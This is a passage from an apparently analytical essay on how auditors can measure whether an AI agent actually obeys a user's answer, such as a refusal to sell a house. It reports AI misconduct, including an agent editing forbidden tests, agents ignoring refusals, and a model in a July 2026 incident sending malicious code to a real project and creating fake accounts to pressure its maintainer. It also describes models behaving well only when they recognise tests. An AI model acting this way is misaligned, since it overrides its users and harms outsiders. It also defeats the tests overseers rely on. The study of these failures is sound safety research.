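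max{0, P(sell | do(yes)) − P(sell | do(no))} ≤ D ≤ min{P(sell | do(yes)), P(stop | do(no))}

Here D lies between 0.5 and 0.6. Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can narrow these limits without further data or assumptions.

The range can be much wider. If the agent sells in half of the runs after either answer, the average effect is zero, but D could be anything from 0 to 50 per cent. D is 0 if the agent tosses a coin and ignores the user. It is 50 per cent if the agent follows the answer in half of the runs and does the opposite in the rest, in which case the answer changes what happens every time. The simplest counterfactual definition counts a difference in either direction, so under it the answer could matter in 50 to 70 per cent of runs in the first example and in 0 to 100 per cent in this one.

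An auditor can get an exact figure by assuming that the agent never sells because of a "no". The decisive share then equals the average effect, which is 50 per cent in the first example and zero in the second. The assumption seems reasonable for a plain request for permission, but the auditor may have wanted to check whether it holds.

The auditor can also divide the runs by what the agent knew. Suppose the user's old emails favour the developer in half of the sales and the tenants in the other half. Whatever the user answers, the agent sells to the developer 95 per cent of the time in the first group and 5 per cent of the time in the second. Overall it still sells to the developer half of the time, but the answer can't be decisive in more than 5 per cent of runs in either group. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) similarly uses partial knowledge of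 the causal structure to tighten the limits. Li and Pearl extend the limits to more than two treatments and outcomes, which an auditor would need if the user could also say "sell to the tenants".

### Comparing the experiment with the logs

Tian and Pearl show that combining experimental results with ordinary records can reveal more than either does alone. Suppose the same agent, which sells 90 per cent of the time after "yes" and 40 per cent after "no" in the experiment, has also dealt with many real users. Half of them said "yes", and the agent sold after 98 per cent of the "yes" answers and 10 per cent of the "no" answers. Judging from these logs alone, the agent appears to follow users' answers very closely.

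In the experiment, though, the agent sold in 40 per cent of the runs with a "no". Half of the runs with a "no" involved users who would have said "no" anyway, and the agent presumably sold in 10 per cent of them, as it did in the logs. To reach 40 per cent overall, it must have sold in 70 per cent of the runs where the user would have said "yes". Perhaps these users' emails made them sound willing, and the agent relied on the emails more than the answer.

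For users who would have said "yes", the agent therefore sells 98 per cent of the time after "yes" and 70 per cent after "no". The answer is decisive for at least 28 per cent of them, and for at most 30 per cent, since the agent stops after "no" in only 30 per cent of these runs. Dividing both figures by 0.98 shows that a "no" would have prevented between 29 and 31 per cent of the sales that followed a real "yes". If one of these users had changed their mind at the last moment, the agent would probably have sold the house anyway.

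The calculation relies on an answer having the same effect whether the user gives it or the auditor types it in.

### Rerunning with the same random numbers

The range of possible shares exists because each run shows only one of the two actions. An auditor who can hold the agent's random choices fixed can see both. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and draws one. One drawing method, Gumbel-max, adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. The auditor can save those random numbers, change the user's answer and draw again with the same numbers.

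Suppose the agent chooses between "sell" and "stop" in a single draw, with the same 90 and 40 per cent chances of selling. Changing "no" to "yes" raises the total for "sell" and lowers the total for "stop". So if the agent sells after "no", it also sells after "yes" with the same random numbers. The answer is therefore decisive in exactly 90 − 40 = 50 per cent of runs.

But the developer could have written the program to draw one number between 0 and 1, and sell after "yes" if the number is below 0.9 and after "no" if it is above 0.6. The agent would still sell 90 and 40 per cent of the time, but if the random number is held fixed, the answer is decisive in 60 per cent of runs. If each answer had its own independent random number, the share would be 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 per cent. For the agent that sells half of the time after either answer, the shares under the three methods are 0, 50 and 25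 per cent.

No user could tell these programs apart. Sharing the noise gives the auditor an exact figure, but the figure depends partly on how the program draws its random numbers. A developer required to meet a minimum decisive share could do so by changing how the numbers are drawn, without changing how often the agent obeys its users. The method of drawing matters less for an agent that responds reliably. If the agent sells 99 per cent of the time after "yes" and 1 per cent after "no", the share is between 98 and 99 per cent under any model of the noise.

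Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, tried shared noise on an agent that configures a mobile network. An operator types an instruction, a language model (Llama 3 8B) turns it into settings, the network runs, and the model writes a report. The operator may then wonder what would have happened after a different instruction. The program can save the model's random numbers, but it can't observe the network's own randomness, such as traffic and signal conditions. Farzaneh and colleagues trained a neural network to infer that randomness from the mobile network's performance, then replayed the episode in a simplified simulator with the new instruction.

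On 100 test cases, replaying in a simplified simulator predicted the data rate with an average error of 0.15, compared with 0.28 for a fresh run on the full network and 0.33 for a fresh run in the simulator. The errors for delay were 0.35, 0.52 and 0.60, respectively. Replaying was more accurate than trying the new instruction on the full network because the fresh run had different random conditions.

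However, the full network was itself a simulation, and Farzaneh and colleagues defined the correct result as what this simulation would do with the same random seed, the number that determines all its random events. They therefore assumed that keeping the seed is the right way to hold everything else equal. A real house sale has no such seed, so the buyer's mood and the user's attention can't be held fixed this way.

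### Rerunning with the original answer as a control

An auditor can rerun an episode several times with each answer and compare how often the agent sells, which avoids having to choose a noise model. They have to include reruns with the original answer, because the agent might act differently on a second try even when the answer is the same.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this kind of control to test whether one model can correct another's mistakes. Its agents process refunds, recalls and damaged stock for a simulated online shop. When an agent fails a task, a second model names one step and proposes a different action. The program repeats every recorded action up to that step, checks that the shop's responses are identical, and substitutes the new action. The original agent continues from that point five times. As a control, it also continues five times after its own original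 action. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

Canale and Soulis first discarded runs whose result was unstable. They kept a failed run if at most 20 per cent of its control reruns succeeded, and a successful run if at least 80 per cent did, which left 103 of 143 runs. Among control reruns of the 62 remaining failures, 3.5 per cent succeeded. Actions proposed by the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points.

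They edited the agent's action, but the same design works for a user's answer. Suppose the user said "yes" and the agent sold the house. If the agent sells again in all five reruns with "yes" and in none with "no", the answer was very probably decisive. If it sells in only three of five reruns with "yes", the original sale was partly luck. An auditor should still keep such unstable runs, because a wavering agent may be the easiest for an answer to sway.

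*Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies a similar method to agents that search for information. It deletes one document from a list of search results, keeps the record of everything before that point, and lets the agent continue. The paper attributes any change in what the agent does next to the missing document. That attribution is justified only if nothing else in the rerun is random, or if reruns with the full list serve as a control.

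Five reruns give a rough estimate, because each one accounts for 20 percentage points of the measured rate. With 100 runs for each answer, an auditor could estimate the 50-point effect in the earlier example to within about 11 points. Detecting a 5-point effect in an agent that sells about half the time would take roughly 1,600 runs for each answer.

### Randomising what an agent hears

Some experiments randomise the feedback during a run, so they don't need to restore an earlier state. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) toss a coin at each possible intervention point. In one test, a Qwen3.5 Flash agent had up to six attempts at coding problems, some of which had contradictory tests that made them impossible to solve honestly. After each of the first five failures, it received either a neutral note or a message encouraging it to edit the tests, which the rules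 forbade.

The message increased the chance that the agent would eventually break the rules by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure and 9.4 after the fifth. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap (0.6 to 6.1 and 2.9 to 15.9), so it is uncertain whether the effect grew. The message added 5.7 points when the agent's code already passed at least 80 per cent of the tests, but only 0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero, when it passed fewer than half. A single average would have hidden when the agent hardly responded to the message. An auditor of a consulting agent would want separate estimates for routine questions and for questions where the agent has a strong reason to prefer one answer.

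Sawarni and colleagues also randomised whether a stronger model reviewed an agent's proposed actions in a simulated shop. The reviewer could approve an action, replace it or ask the customer for more information. For a GPT-5 nano agent, reviews of order cancellations improved the final result, while the effect of reviewing payment changes was unclear. These are average effects, so they don't show how often a review was decisive.

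Randomising real users' answers would be harder to justify, because an auditor can't tell an agent that its user agreed to sell a house when the user refused. Randomising whether the agent asks at all is more acceptable. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) does this. The agent first drafts an answer alone, then may ask a person or a tool for help. The researchers can see whether help would have improved the draft only if the agent asks for it. Their algorithm therefore makes the agent ask with a small probability even when help seems unnecessary, and gives those cases extra weight. If the probability is 5 per cent, each of those cases counts as 20.

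They tested this on medical diagnosis, database queries, household planning and maths. The algorithm asked for help much less often than a model that decided for itself when to ask, and it missed useful help about as often or less often. But comparing a draft with the final version measures only whether asking changed the agent's plan. This is the cruder test, which counts against the agent when the user agrees with its plan.

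### Whether agents use the answers to their own questions

Another way to study dependence is to remove information an agent needs and let the agent ask for it. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from office, coding and tool-use tasks to create 285 incomplete versions. A language model played the user and supplied the missing details if the agent asked. The researchers tested five models released in 2025 and counted a task as completed if the agent succeeded at least once in three attempts.

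On 100 tool-use tasks with missing details, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 47 per cent without the option to ask and 78 per cent with it. The other four models gained between 21 and 32 percentage points. In half of these tasks, agents had failed every time without the missing details, so gains of this size are good evidence that the agents used the replies.

Smaller gains are harder to interpret. On the coding tasks, Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question, but its score for partial progress still rose by 7 points when it had the option to ask. The other three models gained between 4.9 and 8.1 points. Much of their gain could be due to chance or to the option itself. GPT-5.2 also completed 22 percentage points more of the coding tasks, which is harder to attribute to either cause.

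Pu and colleagues also used a language model to look for faults in the runs where agents asked questions. It found that agents failed to integrate the information in 7 to 15 per cent of these runs, depending on the agent. Each label is a judgement about a single conversation, so it doesn't replace a rerun with a different reply.

An agent can also use an answer and do worse on the task. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had a language model play 44 different users, who phrased the same web tasks in their own ways. When GPT-6 Astra was required to ask a question before acting, its completion score on these users' requests barely changed, from 0.434 to 0.421. On tasks that involved taking actions on a website and kept their original instructions, the score fell from 0.583 to 0.472 because the simulated user's replies added constraints, which the agent presumably tried to respect.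 An auditor who looked only at the scores might conclude that the agent's questions were useless, even though the replies changed what it did.

Asking a question doesn't guarantee a useful reply. In the main experiment, only 24 per cent of the agents' 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had left out.

*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of a reply without running the agent again. It calculates the probability of the action the agent chose after the reply, then replaces the reply with "No information found." and calculates the probability of the same action again. The difference in log-probability, averaged over the tokens of the action, becomes a training reward for the question. The similar information reward that Li and colleagues used in their training experiments measures how informative a reply was, but the agent might still ignore an informative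 reply.

Kong and colleagues' measure comes closer to measuring dependence, but it compares the user's reply with no reply rather than with a different reply. Suppose the house-selling agent has a 95 per cent chance of choosing plan 1 if the reply is hidden, 99 per cent if the user says "plan 1" and 1 per cent if they say "plan 2". When the user says "plan 1", the measure is ln(0.99/0.95), or about 0.04, although the other answer would almost certainly have changed the plan. Kong and colleagues prove that the average reward equals the mutual information between replies and actions. But their proof replaces the agent's behaviour when the reply is hidden with its average behaviour over all the replies the user might have given, and an agent that reads "No information found." instead of a reply may not act like that average.

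### Which other answers to try

When an auditor replaces an answer, the new one has to fit the conversation. *Thought Branches* (2025) gives evidence of how much this can matter, from experiments that edited sentences in a model's own reasoning. In test scenarios where the model might resort to blackmail or whistleblowing, sentences written by hand or taken from other contexts had little effect on its decision. Replacements that the model generated at the same point had much larger effects, changing its immediate plan in 67 per cent of the blackmail cases and 87 per cent of the whistleblowing cases. The paper suggests that a model can treat an artificial edit as an error and correct it.

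A user's answer comes from outside the model, so the result may not carry over directly. But a bare "no" after ten enthusiastic messages could look like a typo, and the agent might reasonably ignore it. The auditor should also try an answer that explains the change, such as "no, I met the tenants this morning and I've changed my mind". Answers that other users have given in similar situations are a good source of test replies, although people who have learned that an agent ignores explanations may have stopped giving them.

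The auditor also needs to test different wordings of the same answer. If the agent's action changes as often between "yes" and "yes, go ahead" as between "yes" and "no", it is reacting to the wording more than to the decision.

One realistic answer that reliably changes what an agent does is enough to show that its action depends on the advice it asks for. Showing that no such answer exists is much harder. If an auditor draws 60 answers at random from a realistic collection and none changes the agent's action, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of the answers in the collection would. The sample could still miss a rare answer that would change the action, and that answer may be the one with the best argument.

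The reply can also depend on how the agent asks. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in tasks where an agent has to work out which of several objects a person means. The agent's first question always gets the same prepared reply, however it is worded. An auditor could prepare two replies and alternate them. This would measure how the agent uses an answer it can't influence, but not whether it words its questions fairly.

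### Deciding whether two actions differ

After collecting actions from two sets of reruns, the auditor must decide which differences count. Comparing the exact text is too strict, because the agent may phrase the same offer differently each time. Chen and colleagues instead compare the final state of a website. Two shopping carts count as the same if they contain the same goods in the same quantities, in any order and in equivalent packages. For the house sale, an auditor could compare the buyer, the price and the date the tenants must leave.

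A comparison like this can miss an important difference. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) made 500 changes to software that altered its documented behaviour but still passed all the existing tests. Each change failed a new test written to detect it. They give the example of a scoring program that stops requiring an exact match and accepts answers with a similar meaning. Similarly, two contracts could name the same buyer, price and date, while only one lets the developer cut off the heating.

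Kiyani and colleagues suggest several standards for a material difference. If a task has a correct answer, they count help as useful only if it corrects a wrong answer. For a plan, they require measured quality to improve by more than some threshold. If the source of help is reliable, they treat any change in the output as a sign that the help mattered. The trifler, which lets the answer decide only the signing day, would meet this last standard. An agent that obeys a user's bad decision would fail the standards based on correctness or quality, although genuine consultation may require it to obey.

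### Effects that appear many steps later

An agent may respond to an answer at first and then drift back to its original plan. Suppose the user says "plan 2", the agent replies that it will contact the tenants, and 30 steps later it sells to the developer. Kong and colleagues' measure would give the user's answer a high score because it strongly affected the agent's next action. The measure could also give a low score to an answer that matters, because the agent may collect the same documents after either answer and act differently only when it is time to sign.

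Agents often seem to drift away from what a user said. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents did worse in some runs with a simulated user's request than with the original instructions. In 60 per cent of those runs, the agent acted on a requirement but still got it wrong. Comparing final outcomes would catch such failures, but it would take more reruns because small random differences can add up over a long task.

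The effect of an answer also depends on whether the agent asks again. Suppose the agent asks for permission before drafting the contract, may ask again before signing, and always follows the latest answer. The first answer decides the sale if the agent doesn't ask again, and otherwise has no effect on it. Sawarni and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of one intervention both when later interventions are random and when there are none.

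The effect with no later interventions is hard to estimate because few randomised runs have none. If a coin toss decides each of ten later interventions, only about one run in a thousand has none. Sawarni and colleagues make up for the shortage of such runs with a statistical model of how the effect varies between situations, and warn that the estimates may be wrong if the model is wrong.

They checked a related use of the model in the simulated shop, where they used it to estimate the benefit of reviewing every action of one kind and no others. They also ran the agent 456 times under each of nine such policies, and the direct result fell within the model's 95 per cent confidence interval for eight of them.

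For a refusal of permission, the auditor would want to know what happens if the user says "no" once and never says "yes" afterwards. The auditor would therefore have to follow the agent, including any times it asks again, until the house is sold or the agent gives up.

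## Agents that respond only under test, and answers that are never given

Suppose an auditor reruns many house sales with the user's "yes" changed to "no", and the agent stops every time. The agent may have stopped only because it recognised the test, so it might still go ahead with a sale when a real user says no. More reruns of the same kind can't rule this out.

### Dispositions that disappear when triggered

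"The agent would stop if told no" describes a disposition, much as "the glass would break if struck" does. Philosophers used to analyse such statements as simple conditionals, so that a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in some way if it would respond that way on receiving the stimulus. David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, credits C. B. Martin with refuting this analysis. Martin imagined an "electro-fink", a machine that makes a dead wire live the instant a conductor touches it. Run in reverse, the machine makes a live wire dead at the first touch. The live wire is disposed to pass current into a conductor that touches it, but it never would, because the touch removes the disposition. A disposition is finkish if it vanishes when its trigger arrives.

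Lewis's repair is based on the thing's intrinsic properties. In his example, a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass, ready to toughen it with a spell if anyone strikes it. The glass wouldn't break if struck, but it is physically identical to the other glasses from its production line, so Lewis counts it as equally fragile. It has some intrinsic property that, together with the blow, would cause it to break if the glass kept that property for long enough.

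An agent that recognises tests resembles the wire, but in an audit it may be responding to other signs of a test that accompany the "no", rather than to the "no" itself. If a "no" were enough to make a disobedient agent obedient, the agent would stop whenever anyone refused, and users would have nothing to complain about. Lewis discusses a similar case, in which some earlier event causes both the blow and the loss of fragility. We can exclude the earlier event by supposing that the glass is struck while its past stays the same. Similarly, the intervention do(H="no") sets the user's answer and leaves everything before it unchanged. An auditor can't change the answer so cleanly, because they have to stage the conversation and the agent may notice.

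Suppose the agent always stops after a "no" when it recognises a test, but stops only 70 per cent of the time otherwise. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the auditor will find that it stops in

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97

of the runs. Real users will get 70 per cent, and a larger audit will only estimate the 97 per cent more precisely.

Following Lewis, the auditor could look inside the agent for whatever makes it stop, since its weights are the same in a test and in a real sale. Finding this wouldn't settle whether the agent would stop in a real sale, because the agent could also contain a mechanism for carrying on. Lewis accepts that one thing can have two opposite dispositions, as when a glass has one property that would make it break and another that would remove the first if anyone struck it. *Unfinkable dispositions* argues instead that nothing inside a thing can make its dispositions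 finkish, in which case an agent that suppresses its own obedience was never disposed to obey. The user doesn't have to resolve this dispute, because they only need to know what the agent will do in a real sale.

Lewis's insistence that dispositions depend on intrinsic properties is more useful here. He describes Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to bully because he has a very big brother. The disposition to hurt bullies belongs to the brother. If separate software blocks the sale after a "no", the disposition to stop belongs to that software, not the agent. The user is protected as long as the software is running, so the auditor should test the agent with and without it.

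The repair also has counterexamples. *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (Schrenk, 2010) describes Alexander Bird's "antidotes", which interrupt the chain of events between the stimulus and the response. An agent might register the "no" and begin to cancel the sale, then lose track of the refusal when it summarizes a long conversation. The house is still sold, even though the agent never lost its disposition to stop.

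### Evidence that models recognise tests

Language models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which leading models did so better than chance. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), other researchers found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise alignment tests and often identify their exact purpose. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model remarked on the testing too often for the results to be reliable.

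Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* also cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a compliance gap above 1 per cent, and another which found that a model's remarks about being tested had limited effect on its behaviour. It would therefore be wrong to dismiss a good result just because the model mentioned that it might be in a test.

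Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, met this difficulty at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. They gave eight models simulated hacking exercises based on 100 scenarios, each with a permitted target, and recorded whether the model tried to send malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Of Anthropic's later models, Opus 5 did so in 1 per cent and Opus 5.5 in none. But these later models also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of alignment, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2 per cent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models behave better or just recognise tests more often.

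A clean record can have other causes too. GPT-5.5 never sent malicious code either, but the main reason stated in its reasoning was that the attack would run into practical obstacles. Similarly, if an agent is told not to sell the house and doesn't sell it because the buyer's bank is closed, it isn't obeying the "no".

### Telling a model that its target was real

AISI built these exercises after an incident during one of its own tests in July 2026. Mythos 5, which had access to the real internet, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs it went beyond the limits of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer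 into accepting it.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated, so Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether it attacked because it thought nobody real was involved. They resumed the task from just before the attack, with simulated responses to everything the model did. They also edited the summary of earlier work that the model relies on in long tasks, adding as many as 16 pieces of information which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

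After about four edits, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But it kept attacking at the same rate, and with all 16 edits it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Here the model behaved badly while saying its targets were simulated, and correcting it made no difference. The usual worry is instead that a model behaves better in a test than it would in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues think this was a kind of motivated reasoning. They identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. For example, the model took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. They recommend treating bad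 behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation.

In the experiment, facts that should have ruled out the attack had no effect, while an explicit prohibition stopped it in 88 per cent of runs. An auditor who tests consultation only with a plain "no" might therefore overestimate how well an agent responds to an objection such as "the tenants would lose their home". The attack still went ahead in 12 per cent of runs, but with only 25 runs the 95 per cent confidence interval extends from about 3 to 31 per cent. The prohibition also appeared in the model's summary, and a message from a user might have worked better.

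The auditor also can't save effort by interviewing the agent, because six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The rates varied a lot between models, though. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time in Anthropic's own replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

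All these reruns took place in simulations, so the model may have doubted the edits even when its answers agreed with them. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from the replays because it recognised simulations too often. In the larger set of exercises, it stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. As more models become able to recognise simulations, auditors will find it harder to stage a "no" that an agent believes is real.

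### Refusals that never come

Even if the agent never recognised a test, its record with real users could be misleading. Suppose it asks for permission only when it is confident that the user will say yes, and drops any other sale without asking. This could look considerate, since it saves users from pointless questions. If it asks 3,000 users and they all say yes, it makes 3,000 sales with permission. It might also have sold the house after a "no", but we can't tell from its record because no user has ever refused.

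This agent has only what Carey and Everitt call obedience on distribution, which for a request for permission is

P(A = sell, H = "no") = 0

This holds automatically if nobody says "no". But if the agent would have sold after a refusal, it isn't obedient under do(H="no"), however rare refusals are. Harms's formula had nearly the opposite fault, since it gave a high score to an agent that behaved well only after answers users rarely give.

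An agent can acquire this weakness without any plan to avoid refusals. Carey and Everitt show that utility indifference, which compensates the agent for an unwelcome answer, guarantees only obedience on distribution. The algorithm weights what the agent does after each answer by how likely that answer is. If a "no" has no chance of occurring, all behaviour after it scores the same, so Carey and Everitt have to assume that every answer remains possible whatever the agent does. Causal indifference doesn't need this assumption, because it scores the agent separately under do(H="yes") and do(H="no"). If their other conditions hold, it produces full obedience.

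Ordinary training may have the same gap as utility indifference. If simulated users nearly always approve, training does little to shape how the agent behaves after a refusal. A developer can insert refusals, including in conversations where a real user would have agreed.

An auditor reading logs should therefore count refusals rather than conversations. If 3,000 conversations contain 15 refusals and the agent obeyed them all, then at 95 per cent confidence the record is still consistent with an agent that disobeys up to 18 per cent of refusals. Those 15 may also have been easy to obey because the agent had little to gain from the sale.

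### What 3,000 trials without a failure allow

Suppose the auditor instead sets the answer to "no" in 3,000 independent trials, and the agent stops every time. If its true failure rate is q, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − q)ⁿ

The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of q at which the chance of a perfect record is 0.05, which is approximately 3/n. For 3,000 trials it is about 0.001, so an agent that sells the house after one refusal in 1,000 would still have a 5 per cent chance of a perfect record. If a million users refused a sale, that agent would sell about 1,000 houses without permission. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million trials, and no number of trials would lower it to zero.

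The trials also have to be independent and typical of real use. If the auditor runs each of 100 scenarios 30 times, and the agent always does the same thing within a scenario, there are effectively only 100 trials and the limit is about 3 per cent. If the agent recognised 2,700 of the 3,000 trials as tests, only the other 300 show what it does when it doesn't suspect a test. The limit for those is 1 per cent, and the auditor usually won't know which trials they were.

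How much a failure rate like this matters depends on what a failure can cost. Suppose that using the agent benefits someone by 10 on average, but an unauthorised sale costs them L. If one use in 1,000 ends in an unauthorised sale, the agent is worth about

10 − L/1,000

to them. They would be better off without it if L is above 10,000. Carey and Everitt's theorem puts no limit on L, so it needs obedience with probability 1, but a developer who can set a limit can accept some failures. If no user would lose more than 1,000, an agent that fails once in 1,000 uses is still worth about 9, although the people whose houses it sold might not find the average much comfort.

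Getting from a low failure rate to probability 1 requires an argument about how the system works. For instance, a small, separately verified module, like the one proposed earlier for a shutdown button, could block any contract that lacks a recorded "yes". That would guarantee that the agent can't sign without one, but not that it asked a fair question or that it won't pursue the sale by some route the module doesn't control.

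### Looking inside the model

An auditor could study how an agent represents the user's answer, since the intrinsic basis of the agent's behaviour is in its weights. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to an idea, then test whether that direction predicts or changes what the model does.

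Heidari and colleagues did this for the idea of being in a test. They gave six openly available models, with 7 to 49 billion parameters, 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, the model read that it was talking to a real user in one prompt and to an AI evaluator in the other. The average difference between the activations gave them a direction. They then measured how often a random question from an honesty benchmark scored higher along this direction than a random real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5, and the result was above 0.7 at the best layer of each model. But benchmark questions also differ from real conversations in topic and style, so the direction may partly reflect those differences.

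The models' activations were a poor guide to what they said. Another model, GPT-5.4, rated each reply from 0 to 3 for awareness of a test, and at least 93.9 per cent of each model's replies scored 0. The correlation between this score and the activations never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction correlated with the score at least as strongly. So the auditor can't reliably identify the trials the agent didn't recognise as tests from its replies.

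Heidari and colleagues also edited the activations of four models as they wrote. Adding the direction raised the average score for test awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points, which is good evidence that it can affect what a model says about being tested. Strong edits sometimes produced empty or garbled replies. The experiment did not measure obedience, and it edited the representation of a test rather than of a user's answer.

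To test for consultation, the auditor would need to find a direction for "the user said no". The ignorer may also represent the refusal and still sell the house, so the auditor would then have to edit the representation from "yes" to "no", without changing the text, and see whether the agent stops. This would change the answer as the agent has understood it, and could avoid some of the artificiality of a typed "no" that doesn't fit the conversation. In a second experiment, the auditor could leave the "no" in the text and suppress the direction for being in a test. If the agent then sold the house, its good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test.

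Both experiments assume that a direction represents only one thing. The predictor sells according to what it predicts the user wants, and it might use the same direction for "the user said no" and "the user wouldn't like this". Editing that direction would change its action and make it look as if it had acted on the answer. If the edit changed nothing, the result would also be ambiguous, because the model may store the answer in several places and the edit may have missed some.

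The auditor also has to decide which parts of the model to let change. Lewis rejected a simpler version of his repair, which held the glass's whole intrinsic character fixed during the blow, because a glass that can't bend or vibrate can't break. Similarly, an agent whose activations all stayed fixed couldn't respond to an answer. So the auditor has to let the effects of the edit spread through the model, including any that lead it to classify the conversation as a likely test. Each edit still shows only what happens in one conversation. To extend the result to refusals that nobody has tried, the auditor would need to understand the mechanism well enough to explain why it would work the same way in those cases.
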